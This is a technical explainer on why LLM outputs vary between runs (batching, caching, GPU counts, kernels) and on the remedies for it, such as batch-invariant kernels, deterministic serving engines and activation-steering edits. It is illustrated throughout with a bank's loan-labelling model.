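**Splitting a model across GPUs.** Large models often need several GPUs. In tensor parallelism, each GPU holds a slice of every layer, adds up its share of a sum and combines its subtotal with the others. Going from two GPUs to four changes how the terms of the sum are grouped. In *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) ran the same competition maths problems through Qwen3-8B on one, two, four and eight GPUs. The outputs differed across all four set-ups, and accuracy varied by more than 4%. Pipeline parallelism avoids this problem because each GPU holds whole layers and passes its results on. Cankaya confirmed this with a Mistral model on one, two and four GPUs.

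**Prefix caching.** An engine can store its intermediate results for text that many requests share, such as the bank's standing instructions, and reuse them. Thinking Machines explains how this can change the sums. A kernel that processes tokens in blocks of 32 needs four blocks for a 128-token text. If 80 of those tokens are already cached and the kernel handles the other 48 separately, it needs three blocks plus two. The first loan file of the day might therefore get slightly different logits from an identical file sent a minute later. *The Illusion of Equivalence* (2026) reports that switching caching off altogether in FP16 changed the output for every model and input in its tests. Few production systems would do that, so the result confirms that the mechanism is real but doesn't show how often prefix caching changes an answer in practice.

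**Mixture-of-experts routing.** Many large models contain groups of parameters called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. Hydari and Iqbal stress that the router calculates this choice rather than making it at random. In Cankaya's tests, three such models produced exactly the same results on repeated runs with texts of about 120,000 tokens. But routing can amplify a small difference, since a slight change in the router's scores may send a token to entirely different experts, as Zhang and colleagues note. Some systems also run some experts on the GPU and others on the CPU. *IsoMoE* (2026) treats that placement as a further source of variation, because the two kinds of hardware round differently.

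Changing the hardware or the kernel can change a model's output. Yuan and colleagues ran the same maths problems in 12 configurations, combining two GPU models, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. With one reasoning model in bfloat16, over 90% of the answers diverged somewhere across the 12, compared with 2.2% in FP32. Software alone can have a similar effect. *The Integer Alibi* (Chen, 2026) reports a test that changed one kernel in a compressed Qwen model and kept the hardware, weights and prompts the same. Each version reproduced its own output exactly after a restart, but the two versions differed on all 64 sequences. According to *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels* (Chen, 2026), the serving engine vLLM chooses between these kernels based on the hardware and built-in rules. Moving the loan model to another server could therefore change the kernel without anyone deciding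 to.

### Narrowing down the numerical cause

A bank that runs its own model can separate these causes by changing one condition at a time. It should compare logits as well as output text, because a difference in logits that doesn't change one file's label may change another's.

| Run the same request | A difference points to |
|---|---|
| Alone, twice, on one machine with the same cache state | Sampling still switched on, or atomic adds |
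| Alone, then in batches of several sizes | Kernels that depend on batch size |
| With an empty cache, then with the opening text cached | Prefix caching |
| On different numbers of GPUs | Tensor parallelism |
| On two GPU models, or before and after a software update | Different hardware or kernels |

Testing at only one batch size or text length can miss variation. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a test in which Qwen3-8B answered one prompt alone and in four kinds of batch. Its answer changed only in the batch of eight, starting at token 58. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found no batch effect in their model on texts of 512 tokens. At 384 tokens, batches of 8 and 16 altered the gap between the top two logits at about 54% of positions, while a batch of 32 altered none. A vendor that tested only at 512 tokens could honestly report perfect repeatability, and the bank could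 then see variation on shorter files.

A bank that uses a hosted model can run few of these tests, because the provider controls the batches, caches and hardware. The bank can still measure how often answers change between runs.

### When the decision changes too

Yeh and colleagues directly measured how often models' decisions changed between runs. They wrote 100 fictional cases of chronic kidney disease and asked four commercial models which protective drugs each patient was missing. They gave each model every case three times at temperature 0 and compared only the types of drug it named, not the wording. Grok 4.1 Fast gave the same answer all three times in 89 of the 100 cases. GPT-5.4 did so in 82 cases and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 81, but DeepSeek R1 did so in only 60, and in five cases it gave three different answers.

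The study could not establish why identical questions produced such large differences. Yeh and colleagues suspect batching and rounding, and their records largely rule out a change of provider. But they could not inspect the providers' systems, and sampling remains a possible cause if a provider did not apply the temperature setting.

Averages can hide this kind of change. *Evaluation of a large language model for clinician-facing preoperative cost-communication preparation*, a study of knee-replacement patients, compared three runs of a model on 408 binary classifications. Overall performance was similar across runs, but any two runs agreed on 95.1% to 96.6% of labels, so roughly 14 to 20 labels differed between them.

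Khatchadourian and Franco ran five models on three finance tasks: answering questions about banks' annual reports, writing client summaries and writing database queries. They ran each condition 16 times. At temperature 0, two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters gave identical text every time, while GPT-OSS-120B's text was identical in only 12.5% of runs. They also checked for changed citations and for figures that moved by more than 5%, which matter more to a bank than wording.

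The evidence is weak for their conclusion that smaller models suit regulated work better. Sixteen matching runs out of 16 are compatible with a true match rate as low as about 81%, and the models differed in more than size, including in who served them. Chu and colleagues found that varying the batch size changed between 0.7% and 1.3% of the tokens from Qwen2.5-7B, one of the two models with perfect scores, and fewer of the tokens from the 14-billion-parameter version. The perfect score is therefore probably due more to the tasks and the serving set-up than to the model's size, and a bank that picked a small model for its repeatability would still have to test it under its own traffic.

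## Making inference repeatable, and what it costs

A bank that has traced its changing labels to batching can remove the variation, but this usually makes inference slower. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured the variation by giving two models the same 1,319 school maths problems at three levels of server load, with greedy decoding. Under standard settings, Qwen3-30B-A3B's wording changed on 790 problems and its final answer on 33, or 2.5%. For Llama 3.1 70B, the wording changed on 484 and the answer on 16, or 1.2%. Accuracy stayed between 93% and 95% for both models at every load, so removing the variation would not make them better at maths. If loan labels varied at the same rates, the bank would be accepting slower inference to stop about 1% to 2.5% of them from depending on server load.

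### Kernels that always add in the same order

The best-known remedy is to use batch-invariant kernels, which add up each request's numbers in the same order at every batch size. Thinking Machines rewrote the kernels for normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention. On a single GPU, the model's other operations handle each number separately, so they have no order of addition that could vary.

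Normalisation rescales an activation by its average size, which takes one sum per token. The batch-invariant kernel computes each token's whole sum on a single core. If there are fewer tokens than cores, some cores sit idle.

A matrix multiplication kernel splits its output into tiles, normally choosing a tile size to suit the batch. Thinking Machines instead used one compiled configuration for every batch size, which lost about 20% of performance compared with NVIDIA's standard library. Gond and colleagues measured a 63% loss for the same kernels on a matrix from Llama 3.1 8B, so the loss seems to vary a lot with the matrix and the hardware.

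Attention is harder because the number of terms grows with the text. To generate a token after a 1,000-token file, the kernel combines 1,000 entries from the KV cache, the store of intermediate results for earlier tokens. It usually splits them between cores, and four splits of 250 entries round differently from two splits of 500. Thinking Machines therefore fixed the size of each split instead of the number of splits. At a size of 256, the 1,000 entries always fall into three splits of 256 and one of 232. The engine also writes new entries into the cache before the kernel runs, so the layout is the same whether or not the opening text was already cached.

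LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a further fix that long prompts need. Serving engines process prompts in chunks. If two 6,000-token prompts arrive together and a chunk holds 8,192 tokens, the engine would normally cut the second prompt at token 2,192. If the first prompt were shorter, the cut would fall elsewhere. SGLang's deterministic mode cuts only at multiples of the split size, which is 2,048 in this example.

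In early tests, the slowdown looked tolerable. Thinking Machines sent 1,000 short requests to Qwen3-8B on one GPU. The vLLM engine took 26 seconds by default, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant kernels, and 42 seconds with a better attention kernel. LMSYS reported that SGLang slowed by an average of 34% with two of its three attention kernels.

Slowdowns have been greater for larger models under heavier traffic. Xin and colleagues ran a 70-billion-parameter model and a mixture-of-experts model on four GPUs, and found that the engines' deterministic modes took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per output token as the standard settings. Some of the largest slowdowns came from overloaded runs, in which requests arrived faster than the slower kernels could process them.

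Deterministic inference can also slow requests that do not need it. Gond and colleagues had SGLang generate text for ten requests at once, at a combined 845 tokens per second. Adding an eleventh ordinary request raised the total to 931, because a fuller batch uses the GPU better. When the eleventh request needed deterministic output, the total fell to 415, which they report as a 56% drop. All eleven requests shared one batch and therefore one set of kernels, so the deterministic request slowed the other ten. If a bank ran its loan model and customer chatbot on the same server, making the loan model's output repeatable would slow the chatbot too.

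### What vLLM and SGLang support

vLLM and SGLang both have a switch for batch-invariant kernels. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* still describes the feature as beta. The feature supports recent NVIDIA, AMD and Intel hardware, and the developers list the models they have tested, including versions of Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and GPT-OSS. It also supports models split across several GPUs, provided their sums meet a size restriction, as they do in all the listed models. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* lists several attention kernels. Prefix caching works with most of them but not with FlashInfer, so a bank that relies on caching its standing instructions has to choose another kernel.

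It matters whether a model is on the engine's list of tested models. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared full sets of logits bit by bit while varying the batch, the chunk size, the use of cached text, and whether the engine read a token as part of a prompt or generated it. On Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM's batch-invariant mode matched on all 784 comparisons with either of two attention kernels. SGLang's deterministic mode did the same with one kernel, but with the other it matched on only 3 of 384 comparisons between reading and generating. On Gemma 3 4B, which is not on vLLM's list, both engines had mismatches under every kind of change. With one kernel, vLLM matched on 193 of 296 batch comparisons and on none of the 90 that varied the chunk size.

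Qin and colleagues note that such mismatches are not necessarily bugs, and many would not change a word of the output. But a bank that wants bit-exact replay can't assume that the switch provides it.

They also built their own engine, Vosti, with a computer-checked proof that scheduling and caching do not affect a request's logits. Vosti matched on all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. The proof holds for one fixed model and configuration, and assumes the compiler and GPU work as specified. Vosti generated text 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant modes, but took longer than SGLang's deterministic modes to finish a simulated working session.

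Internal edits also need to be checked for repeatability. vLLM fixes the order of addition for LoRA add-ons, a common way to fine-tune a model without changing its original weights, but the vLLM page does not mention activation steering. Adding a steering vector should be repeatable because it changes each number in the activation separately. Removing a direction is riskier because the software first has to compute how much of that direction is present by summing over the whole activation, and the order of that sum also has to be fixed.

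### Keeping the fast kernels

Three newer systems try to avoid most of the slowdown by relying on the fact that many standard kernels vary less than people assume.

Xin and colleagues observe that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant. Results vary because the engine picks a different kernel or setting for each batch. Their system, Detent, fixes the few values that this choice depends on (six for Llama 3.1 70B), then searches for the fastest permitted settings for the expected traffic. The search took 10 to 19 minutes, and latency per output token was then 1.04 to 1.17 times the standard. Settings tuned for one kind of traffic can be slow for another. When the researchers served long documents with settings tuned for chat, latency rose to as much as 4.17 times that of settings tuned for long documents.

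LLM-42, from Gond and colleagues, lets the engine generate text with its ordinary kernels and checks the result afterwards. It relies on a property called position invariance: at a fixed batch size, a request gets the same result in any position and next to any neighbours. The check works in three steps:

1. The engine generates a run of candidate tokens, say 64, in the normal way.
2. It replays them in a single pass that always has the same size, so the order of addition never changes. This is much faster than generating them, because the engine processes all the tokens together.
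3. It releases the tokens up to the first mismatch, uses the replay's token at that point, discards the rest and carries on from there.

If the fast run gives "income is stable and" but the replay gives "steady" as the third word, the engine releases "income is steady" and drops "and". It also replaces the stored intermediate results with those from the replay, because small differences in them could change later tokens.

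Only requests that require determinism go through the check. When one request in eleven required it, LLM-42 produced 911 tokens per second, against 415 for SGLang's deterministic mode. This suits a bank whose loan model shares a server with a chatbot, because only the loan requests need to be repeatable. But LLM-42 cannot yet share cached text between requests, so the engine would have to reprocess the bank's standing instructions for every loan file.

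The evidence conflicts on how fast LLM-42 is when every request needs the check. Gond and colleagues found it faster than SGLang's deterministic mode in seven of eight offline workloads. In *CORUN*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) found it slower than vLLM's batch-invariant mode. In their tests, it also discarded 18% of the tokens it generated with Qwen3-8B and 45% with a mixture-of-experts model, perhaps because a slight difference can send a token to other experts. Both teams tested LLM-42 against rival systems on their own set-ups, so a bank would have to measure it on its own traffic.

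CoRun, a system that Zhao and colleagues propose, processes each prompt alone and then generates text in batches of 256 slots, filling empty slots with dummy tokens. Because the batch size is fixed, position invariance keeps a request's results the same whichever slot it occupies. The exceptions are attention and the sums across GPUs, for which CoRun fixes the order of operations directly. In one test with 32 requests, a generation step took 19.4 milliseconds with standard kernels, 32.6 with CoRun and 88.4 with batch-invariant kernels. Across three large models, CoRun's throughput was 15% to 324% higher than that of vLLM's batch-invariant mode.

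CoRun is slow mainly because it reads prompts one at a time. In a burst of requests, it spent the first 30 seconds reading prompts and generated nothing, while the standard engine finished the whole job in 37 seconds. Fixing the order of operations in attention reduced throughput by a further 15% to 41% when prompts varied in length, but by only 1% to 9% when they were similar. CoRun also wastes most of its work when few requests are active. With a single request, padding to more than 64 slots made it slower than the batch-invariant kernels. It would suit a bank that processes a large backlog of loan files overnight much better than one that answers applicants as they apply.

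### Other GPU counts, other kernels and higher precision

The remedies so far assume a fixed number of GPUs. Zhang and colleagues removed that requirement with kernels that follow the same tree of additions within and across GPUs. Suppose a sum has eight blocks. The tree always adds the blocks in pairs, then combines the pair sums into two halves, then adds the halves. With two GPUs, each computes one half, and with four, each computes one pair, but the kernels still add the same numbers in the same order. The results were identical to the last bit for every number of GPUs. A bank that never changes its GPU count can get the same benefit by fixing that number in its configuration.

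Changing the kernel is another problem, which Chen partly solved for models compressed to 8-bit integers. Adding integers involves no rounding, so the order of addition does not matter. Differences arise afterwards, when the kernel multiplies each total by two scale factors and rounds the result, because different kernels may apply the factors in different orders. If every factor is a power of two, multiplying by it changes only the exponent of a floating-point number, much as multiplying by 10 only moves the decimal point, so both orders give the same answer.

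Chen rebuilt three Qwen3 models this way, recomputing the integer weights from the originals. Two kernels that had agreed on none of eight test prompts then produced identical text on all eight, for every model. The models' perplexity, a measure of how badly they predict text, changed by −0.28% to +0.48%. The test covered one pair of kernels on one type of GPU. Attention and normalisation still use floating-point sums, so this method complements batch invariance rather than replacing it.

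Higher precision is the simplest option. In tests by Yuan and colleagues, 32-bit numbers removed most but not all of the divergence, as Zhao and colleagues also point out. Moving from 16 to 32 bits doubles the memory the weights need, from 140 to 280 gigabytes for a 70-billion-parameter model.

| Remedy | Same result at any batch size? | On any number of GPUs? | With another kernel? |
|---|---|---|---|
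| Batch-invariant kernels, Detent, LLM-42, CoRun | Yes, if the model passes testing | No | No |
| One tree of additions across GPUs | Yes, with batch-invariant kernels | Yes | No |
| Power-of-two scales | Not by themselves | Not by themselves | Yes, for the pair tested |
| 32-bit numbers | Usually | Usually | Usually |

None of these remedies guarantees identical results on a different model of GPU. A bank that may need to replay a decision years later should keep some of the old hardware or accept reproducing only the label.

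### Repeatable sampling above temperature 0

Repeatability does not require greedy decoding. SGLang can sample at any temperature and still repeat its choice, using a method that LMSYS describes. For each candidate token $i$, the software computes a number $u_i$ between 0 and 1 from the seed. It turns this into a noise term, $g_i = -\ln(-\ln u_i)$, and picks the token with the highest value of

$$\frac{z_i}{T} + g_i$$

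where $z_i$ is the logit and $T$ the temperature. Over many seeds, this selects each token exactly as often as ordinary sampling would. With one seed, the noise is always the same, so the same logits always give the same token.

In the loan example, the logits are 2.5 for "approve", 1.35 for "decline" and 1.0 for "refer". If a seed adds noise of 0.1, 1.6 and 0.3, the totals at temperature 1 are 2.6, 2.95 and 1.3, so the model declines the file. It will do so on every run with that seed, although about 64% of seeds lead to "approve". Because a repeatable label can still result from an unlucky draw, the bank has a good reason to use greedy decoding for its actual decisions.

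SGLang accepts a seed even when its deterministic mode is off, but batching can then change the logits. Using a seed with deterministic mode on doesn't guarantee repeatable outputs either. Xin and colleagues found that seeded outputs changed in all 20 tests in which a neighbouring request used greedy decoding or top-p sampling, which draws only from the most likely tokens. The outputs stayed the same when every request in the batch used plain temperature sampling. A server that has to repeat sampled answers should therefore refuse requests with other decoding settings.

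### What customers of a hosted model can fix

A bank that calls a model through a provider's interface can't choose the kernels, the batch size or the number of GPUs, and with many of the strongest models it can't select greedy decoding. Even where a provider offers a seed, setting it doesn't guarantee identical outputs. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI, in its 2024 documentation, promised only "mostly consistent" outputs for requests with the same seed.

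The bank controls everything it sends, so it can fix the prompt, the order of the retrieved passages and, if the provider offers dated versions, the model version. It can also call the model several times on each file and take the majority label. If a model gives one label with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1, two single calls agree 82% of the time. Two majority votes, each over three calls, agree about 95% of the time, at three times the price. Voting helps much less on the files that most need it, where the labels are close to evenly split.

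The most reliable method is to store the first answer and return it whenever the same input arrives again. This makes the bank's service repeatable but does not show an examiner whether the model would give that answer again. The bank should be clear about whether it is claiming that the service is repeatable or that the model is.

### An acceptance test

A bank can check that a model is repeatable before accepting it, whether the bank or a vendor runs the model. The bank should run the test with the internal edit switched on, because the edit is part of the computation.

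1. **Fix the configuration.** Write down the model files, edit, engine version, kernels, GPU model, GPU count and decoding settings.
2. **Choose the files.** Include very short and very long ones, and some whose top two labels have nearly equal logits. Qin and colleagues picked prompt lengths close to the points at which an engine changes its batching or chunking, where mismatches are most likely.
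3. **Make a reference.** Run each file alone, from an empty cache, and save every token and its logits.
4. **Vary the load.** Repeat the files on a quiet server, at normal traffic and at peak. Place them next to short requests, long requests and requests with other decoding settings.
5. **Vary the cache.** Repeat them with none, some and all of the opening text already stored.
6. **Restart.** Repeat them after restarting the server, and on a second machine of the same type.
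7. **Change the GPU count.** If the service may ever run on a different number of GPUs, test each number. If not, check that the server refuses to start with the wrong one.
8. **Compare token by token.** Record the position of the first mismatch in each answer, and whether the label changed. For bit-exact replay, compare the logits too.

A test with short answers can easily miss mismatches. Zhao and colleagues tested CoRun with 32 prompts per model and at most eight output tokens per prompt, or at most 256 tokens per model. At the lowest rate that Chu and colleagues found, 0.3% of tokens changing with batch size, an engine with no fix would produce 256 tokens without a mismatch about 46% of the time. The CoRun test is informative only because it also required the probability of each chosen token to match exactly, which catches changes too small to alter a word. Xin and colleagues similarly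 compared the exact probabilities of the first 16 tokens under 26 conditions.

If 1,000 representative files produce no mismatch, the bank can be 95% confident that the true mismatch rate is below about 0.3%. With 100 files, it can only be confident that the rate is below about 3%. The bank should repeat the test after every software update or change to the edit. It should also time the responses during the test, because published slowdowns range from 4% to tenfold.

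### Does a single repeatable answer hide too much?

Joshi and colleagues argue that making inference deterministic is usually the wrong goal. A language model computes probabilities for many possible answers, but greedy decoding shows only one. If the loan model always prints "approve", nobody sees that it gave "decline" a 20% chance. The risk is greater in safety testing, because a harmful answer with a probability of 1% may never appear under greedy decoding, while 100 independent samples would have about a 63% chance of including it. They add that determinism helps attackers, because a prompt that fools the model once will fool it every time.

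They would rather have developers aim for a stable distribution of answers, or for stable meaning. In one experiment, they gave 17 models four standard language tests in original and reworded form, and measured how much of its original accuracy each model kept on the reworded questions. Claude kept 79% to 82% with greedy decoding and 85% to 91% with a majority vote over ten sampled answers.

That result supports sampling several answers, but it is weak evidence against deterministic inference. The sampled version had ten attempts at each question and the greedy version had one, so some of the gain probably came from voting. The experiment also compared two ways of choosing tokens, whereas batch-invariant kernels make the logits repeatable and work with either method. A bank could generate ten answers with different seeds on a deterministic engine, take the same vote and replay all ten later.

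Joshi and colleagues accept that deterministic modes are indispensable for debugging and for checking that an update has not broken anything, but they object to making determinism the default for deployment and evaluation. Their objection applies fully to a vendor that tests a model with one greedy run per case and reports the result as evidence of safety.

The bank can meet both goals on one system. It can use greedy decoding for its decisions, so that it can replay them, and sample with many recorded seeds when it evaluates the model. If a fifth of the seeded runs decline a file that greedy decoding always approves, as in the loan example, the bank has a good reason to send that file to an underwriter.

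## Making the edit: what it changes and what it leaves random

Once the bank's serving engine gives the same logits for the same file, the bank can edit the model to make it label files with thin credit histories "refer". Most internal edits are fixed formulas, so the same activation always produces the same edited activation. The edit is therefore repeatable, but the label may not be, because the software may still choose a token at random from the new logits.

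### Computing a direction

The bank starts with two contrasting sets of old files, which might be a few hundred that underwriters think the model should have referred and a few hundred that it was right to approve. The two groups should otherwise be as alike as possible. If the thin-credit applicants are also younger, the direction will partly encode age, and the edited model may refer people for being young.

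The engineer runs the model on every file and saves the activation at one layer and one token position, often the last position before the label. The simplest direction is the average activation for one group minus the average for the other. In the toy model with two-number activations, suppose two "refer" files have (0.4, 1.2) and (0.6, 1.6), and two "approve" files have (1.5, 0.6) and (1.9, 0.2). The "refer" average is (0.5, 1.4) and the "approve" average is (1.7, 0.4). Subtracting the second from the first gives (−1.2, 1.0), the same steering vector that moved "refer" to the top in the first loan example.

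*Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (Desai, Huang and Zhu, 2026) also divides the difference by its length, so the direction $v$ has length 1 and a separate number, α, sets the strength. In this example the difference has length about 1.56, so $v$ is roughly (−0.77, 0.64). On the original loan file, "refer" overtakes "approve" once α passes about 1.3.

An engineer can also train a vector instead of averaging activations. When Stoehr and colleagues fitted vectors to the same task several times, they got a different direction each time. A bank that trains its vector should keep the vector itself, because repeating the training may not reproduce it.

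The right layer and strength have to be found by experiment, because no formula gives them. Desai and colleagues tried several layers and compared edits before and after normalisation. The bank would have to do much the same, on files it used neither to compute the direction nor to run the final test. It also has to decide whether to edit at every token of the prompt, only at the generated tokens, or at a single token, and this choice matters a lot once the engine starts caching.

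### Adding a direction and removing one

To add a direction, the software computes

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

where $h$ is the original activation and $h'$ the edited one. This shifts every activation by the same amount, whatever the file contains.

To remove a direction, it computes

$$h' = h - \alpha (h \cdot v)\, v$$

The term $h \cdot v$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry and sums the results, which measures how much of $v$ the activation contains. With α at 1, the edit removes the $v$ component entirely. Values between 0 and 1 weaken that component, values above 1 reverse it, and negative values strengthen it. The formula works only if $v$ has length 1. If $v$ were twice as long, both $h \cdot v$ and the $v$ it multiplies would double, so the edit would subtract four times as much as it should.

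If $v$ = (1, 0) and two files have activations (2, 1) and (0.5, 1), adding $v$ with α = −2 gives (0, 1) and (−1.5, 1), so the second file's component along $v$ overshoots zero. Removing $v$ with α = 1 gives (0, 1) for both. In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) treat removal as a kind of addition whose strength depends on the activation, which shows why the two edits can give the same result for one file and different results for the next.

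### Two tokens, four strengths

Now let the two entries of $h$ = (2, 1) be the logits for "approve" and "refer", with no other tokens. At temperature 1, softmax gives "approve" a probability of 0.731. Removing $v$ = (1, 0) with α = 1 changes the activation to (0, 1), and the probability of "approve" drops to 0.269. "Refer" is now more likely than "approve", as the bank wanted.

If the software samples its labels, choosing "approve" with probability $p$ and "refer" otherwise, two runs on this file give different labels with probability $2p(1-p)$.

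| α | Edited activation | Probability of "approve" | Greedy choice | Two sampled runs disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no edit) | (2, 1) | 0.731 | approve | 39.3% |
| 0.5 | (1, 1) | 0.500 | a tie | 50.0% |
| 1 | (0, 1) | 0.269 | refer | 39.3% |
| 2 | (−2, 1) | 0.047 | refer | 9.0% |

The disagreement is 39.3% both before the edit and at α = 1. The edit swapped the two probabilities, so the label was no more repeatable than before, even though the formula gave the same activation every time.

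At α = 0.5 the logits tie, so the label that greedy decoding picks depends on rounding. On an engine without batch invariance, that label could change with server traffic.

Disagreement falls at α = 2 because the gap between the logits has grown from 1 to 3. A vendor could truthfully report that this edit made sampled answers more consistent. But greedy decoding on a batch-invariant engine would have removed all the disagreement at α = 1, without moving the activation as far from the value the trained model produces.

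The edit also changes which files are close to a tie. Suppose every file has 1 as its second entry. Without the edit, the unstable files are those whose first entry is close to 1. With α = 0.5, the unstable files are those whose first entry is close to 2, and those may have been stable before. An acceptance test on the unedited model would therefore check the wrong near-ties.

### Writing a removal into the weights

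An engineer can sometimes get the effect of a removal by changing the stored weights, with nothing extra to compute while the model runs. Each layer adds its results to a running total called the residual stream. A block in the layer does this by multiplying an internal list of numbers $z$ by a matrix $W$, so it contributes $Wz$. Since $(h \cdot v)v$ is the same as $vv^\top h$, removing $v$ from that contribution gives

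$$Wz - \alpha vv^\top Wz = (W - \alpha vv^\top W)\,z$$

The engineer can therefore compute $W' = W - \alpha vv^\top W$ once and store it in place of $W$. Suppose $W$ has the rows (2, 0) and (1, 1), and $z$ is (1, 0), so that $Wz$ = (2, 1). With $v$ = (1, 0) and α = 1, the edit sets the first row of $W$ to zero. Then $W'z$ = (0, 1), the same result as removing the component along $v$ from $Wz$.

Editing one matrix isn't enough, because other layers can write the direction back. *WAQS* (2026) describes the usual method, which projects the direction out of every matrix that writes to the residual stream. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* similarly concludes that, for weight updates in general, matching an update by changing activations requires changing them throughout the model, not only at a chosen layer.

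For partial removals, editing the running total and editing the weights give different results. Suppose two layers each write 1 unit along $v$ and α is 0.5. If the software halves the running total after each layer, the first unit becomes 0.5, the second layer brings the total to 1.5, and the next halving leaves 0.75. With edited weights, each layer writes 0.5 and the total is 1. The two versions agree at α = 1, but the bank can't tune a partial α with one version and then ship the other.

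Some layers have a bias, a stored list of constants that the layer adds to its output. An engineer can fold an added vector into this bias, because $(Wz + b) + \alpha v$ equals $Wz + (b + \alpha v)$. If a layer has no bias, the engineer can create one where the architecture allows it. *WAQS* relies on the same fact to fold its own edits, which combine a matrix and a constant, into the weights. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) states that weights cannot absorb an added vector, because the vector is a constant that does not depend on the activation, but this is true only of the matrix $W$.

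A weight edit applies to every request and every token. If the bank wants to steer only the loan requests, or only the token that carries the label, it has to do so at run time. Weight edits and run-time steering also round differently, even where they are mathematically equivalent, so if an examiner replays a steered decision on a weight-edited copy, the logits may not match to the last bit.

### Features and single facts

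The direction can also come from a sparse autoencoder instead of averages of raw activations. This is a second network that rewrites an activation as a mixture of a few features from a large set. Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *Right Token, Right Time*, run one on texts that show the target behaviour and on neutral texts. They pick the features whose average activity differs most between the two, sum their directions and scale the sum to length 1. They then use the resulting direction in the addition formula, with a negative α to suppress the behaviour.

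They expect such a direction to carry less unrelated information than a difference of averages. This is plausible, and it would lower the bank's risk of encoding age along with credit history. But they also cite AxBench, a benchmark on which simple baselines could rival directions from sparse autoencoders, so the bank should try the difference of averages too.

An engineer can also clamp a feature, or hold it at a fixed value. If the feature's current value is $f$, its direction is $d$ and the target is $c$, the edit is $h' = h + (c - f)d$. *Transmuting prompts into weights* (2025) gives the example of "Golden Gate Claude", a 2024 demonstration in which Anthropic held a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge at a high value. Features can also guide edits to the weights. In *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (2025), Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues split the vectors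 stored in a model's weights into features and delete those linked to an unwanted concept.

ROME, which Kevin Meng and colleagues published in 2022, is the best-known method for changing a single fact. It treats a matrix inside the model as a lookup table, in which an input $k$, standing for a subject such as the Eiffel Tower, produces an output $Wk$ that carries facts about it. To make $k$ produce a new output $t$, the simplest edit is

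$$W' = W + \frac{(t - Wk)\,k^\top}{k^\top k}$$

Multiplying $W'$ by $k$ gives exactly $t$. This is a rank-one edit, because the added matrix is the product of one column and one row. The edit also changes the output for any other input $z$, in proportion to its overlap with $k$. If $k \cdot z$ is 30% of $k \cdot k$, the output for $z$ changes 30% as much as the output for $k$. ROME's formula replaces $k^\top$ with a version adjusted for the inputs the matrix usually receives, which reduces the effect on other inputs.

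Like ROME, a removal is a rank-one edit, but it blocks one direction in the output for every input, while ROME targets the output for one input. ROME might suit a bank that wants to update one fact in the model, such as the limit for automatic approvals. It is a poor fit for "refer every thin-credit file" because that rule covers many different inputs.

### Edits that aim at consistency

A few researchers have looked for consistency inside models. In *Enhancing Semantic Consistency of Large Language Models through Model Editing*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to make Llama 2 7B give the same answer when they reworded an instruction. For each of three classification tasks, they had GPT-4 write 30 versions of the instruction. They used 24 to build the edit and held out 6 to test it.

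They collected 250 pairs of prompts to which the model gave matching answers and 250 to which it did not. For each component of the model, mostly attention heads, they trained a small classifier to predict from its activations whether the answers would match. They took the components with the most accurate classifiers and added a vector to the output of each. To compute the vector, they subtracted the average activation over all prompts from the average on prompts from matching pairs, then multiplied the difference by a strength of 5.

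The table gives accuracy in percent, followed by the standard deviation of accuracy across wordings. A smaller standard deviation means the wording matters less.

| Task | Unedited | Edited | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do two sentences mean the same? | 67.15 ± 5.36 | 68.62 ± 4.47 | 80.14 ± 2.40 |
| Is a review positive? | 85.66 ± 4.88 | 89.90 ± 4.54 | 91.39 ± 1.94 |
| Yes-or-no questions | 46.40 ± 10.55 | 57.50 ± 5.10 | 81.80 ± 3.87 |

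The edit's effect depended on its components, direction and strength. On the first task, applying the same edit to random components raised the spread to 10.86, and using a random direction raised it to 6.20. On the reviews, a strength of 3 cut the spread to 2.98, but a strength of 9 raised it to 7.50 and lowered accuracy by about two points.

Ordinary fine-tuning on the same number of examples did better on all three tasks, with a 24-point gain in accuracy on the yes-or-no questions. It took 12 to 23 times as much computing, but still less than three GPU-hours per task. For a bank, the extra computing is trivial compared with that gain in accuracy.

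A small spread in accuracy across wordings doesn't show that each loan file keeps its label when someone rewords the prompt, because two wordings can both score 90% while getting different items wrong. The test sets also over-represent items on which the unedited model's answers varied, so the figures do not estimate how often wording matters in normal use. The edit addresses variation caused by rewording, not variation between runs of an identical prompt.

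Work on "entropy neurons" bears more directly on the randomness of sampling. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) found neurons in GPT-2 and Llama 2 7B that write mostly into directions that have almost no effect on the logits. They still affect the output through normalisation, which divides the activation by its overall size. When such a neuron makes the activation bigger, normalisation shrinks everything else in it, and all the logits move closer together. This flattens the probabilities but barely changes the ranking of tokens.

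An engineer could in principle turn these neurons down to make a model more decisive. In the two-token example, tripling both logits from (2, 1) to (6, 3) would keep "approve" as the more likely token and cut the disagreement between sampled runs from 39.3% to 9.0%. But setting the temperature to one third also multiplies every logit by three. A bank that runs its own model can already do that, so it would gain little from an edit that has the same effect less precisely. The study's aim was to explain how models regulate confidence, and it did not propose the neurons as a repeatability control.

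### Running the edit on a serving engine

Standard vLLM has no setting for activation steering, so engineers add it with a plug-in. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes one from IBM. Its configuration file specifies the steering method, the strength, the layers and the path to the vector file. Any request can override these settings, so the bank could steer its loan requests without steering its chatbot on the same server.

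This flexibility makes mistakes easy. The configuration file lists only the defaults, so it does not show which edit a particular loan file received. It also refers to the vector by path, so if someone saves a new vector under the old name, the model's behaviour changes while the configuration stays the same.

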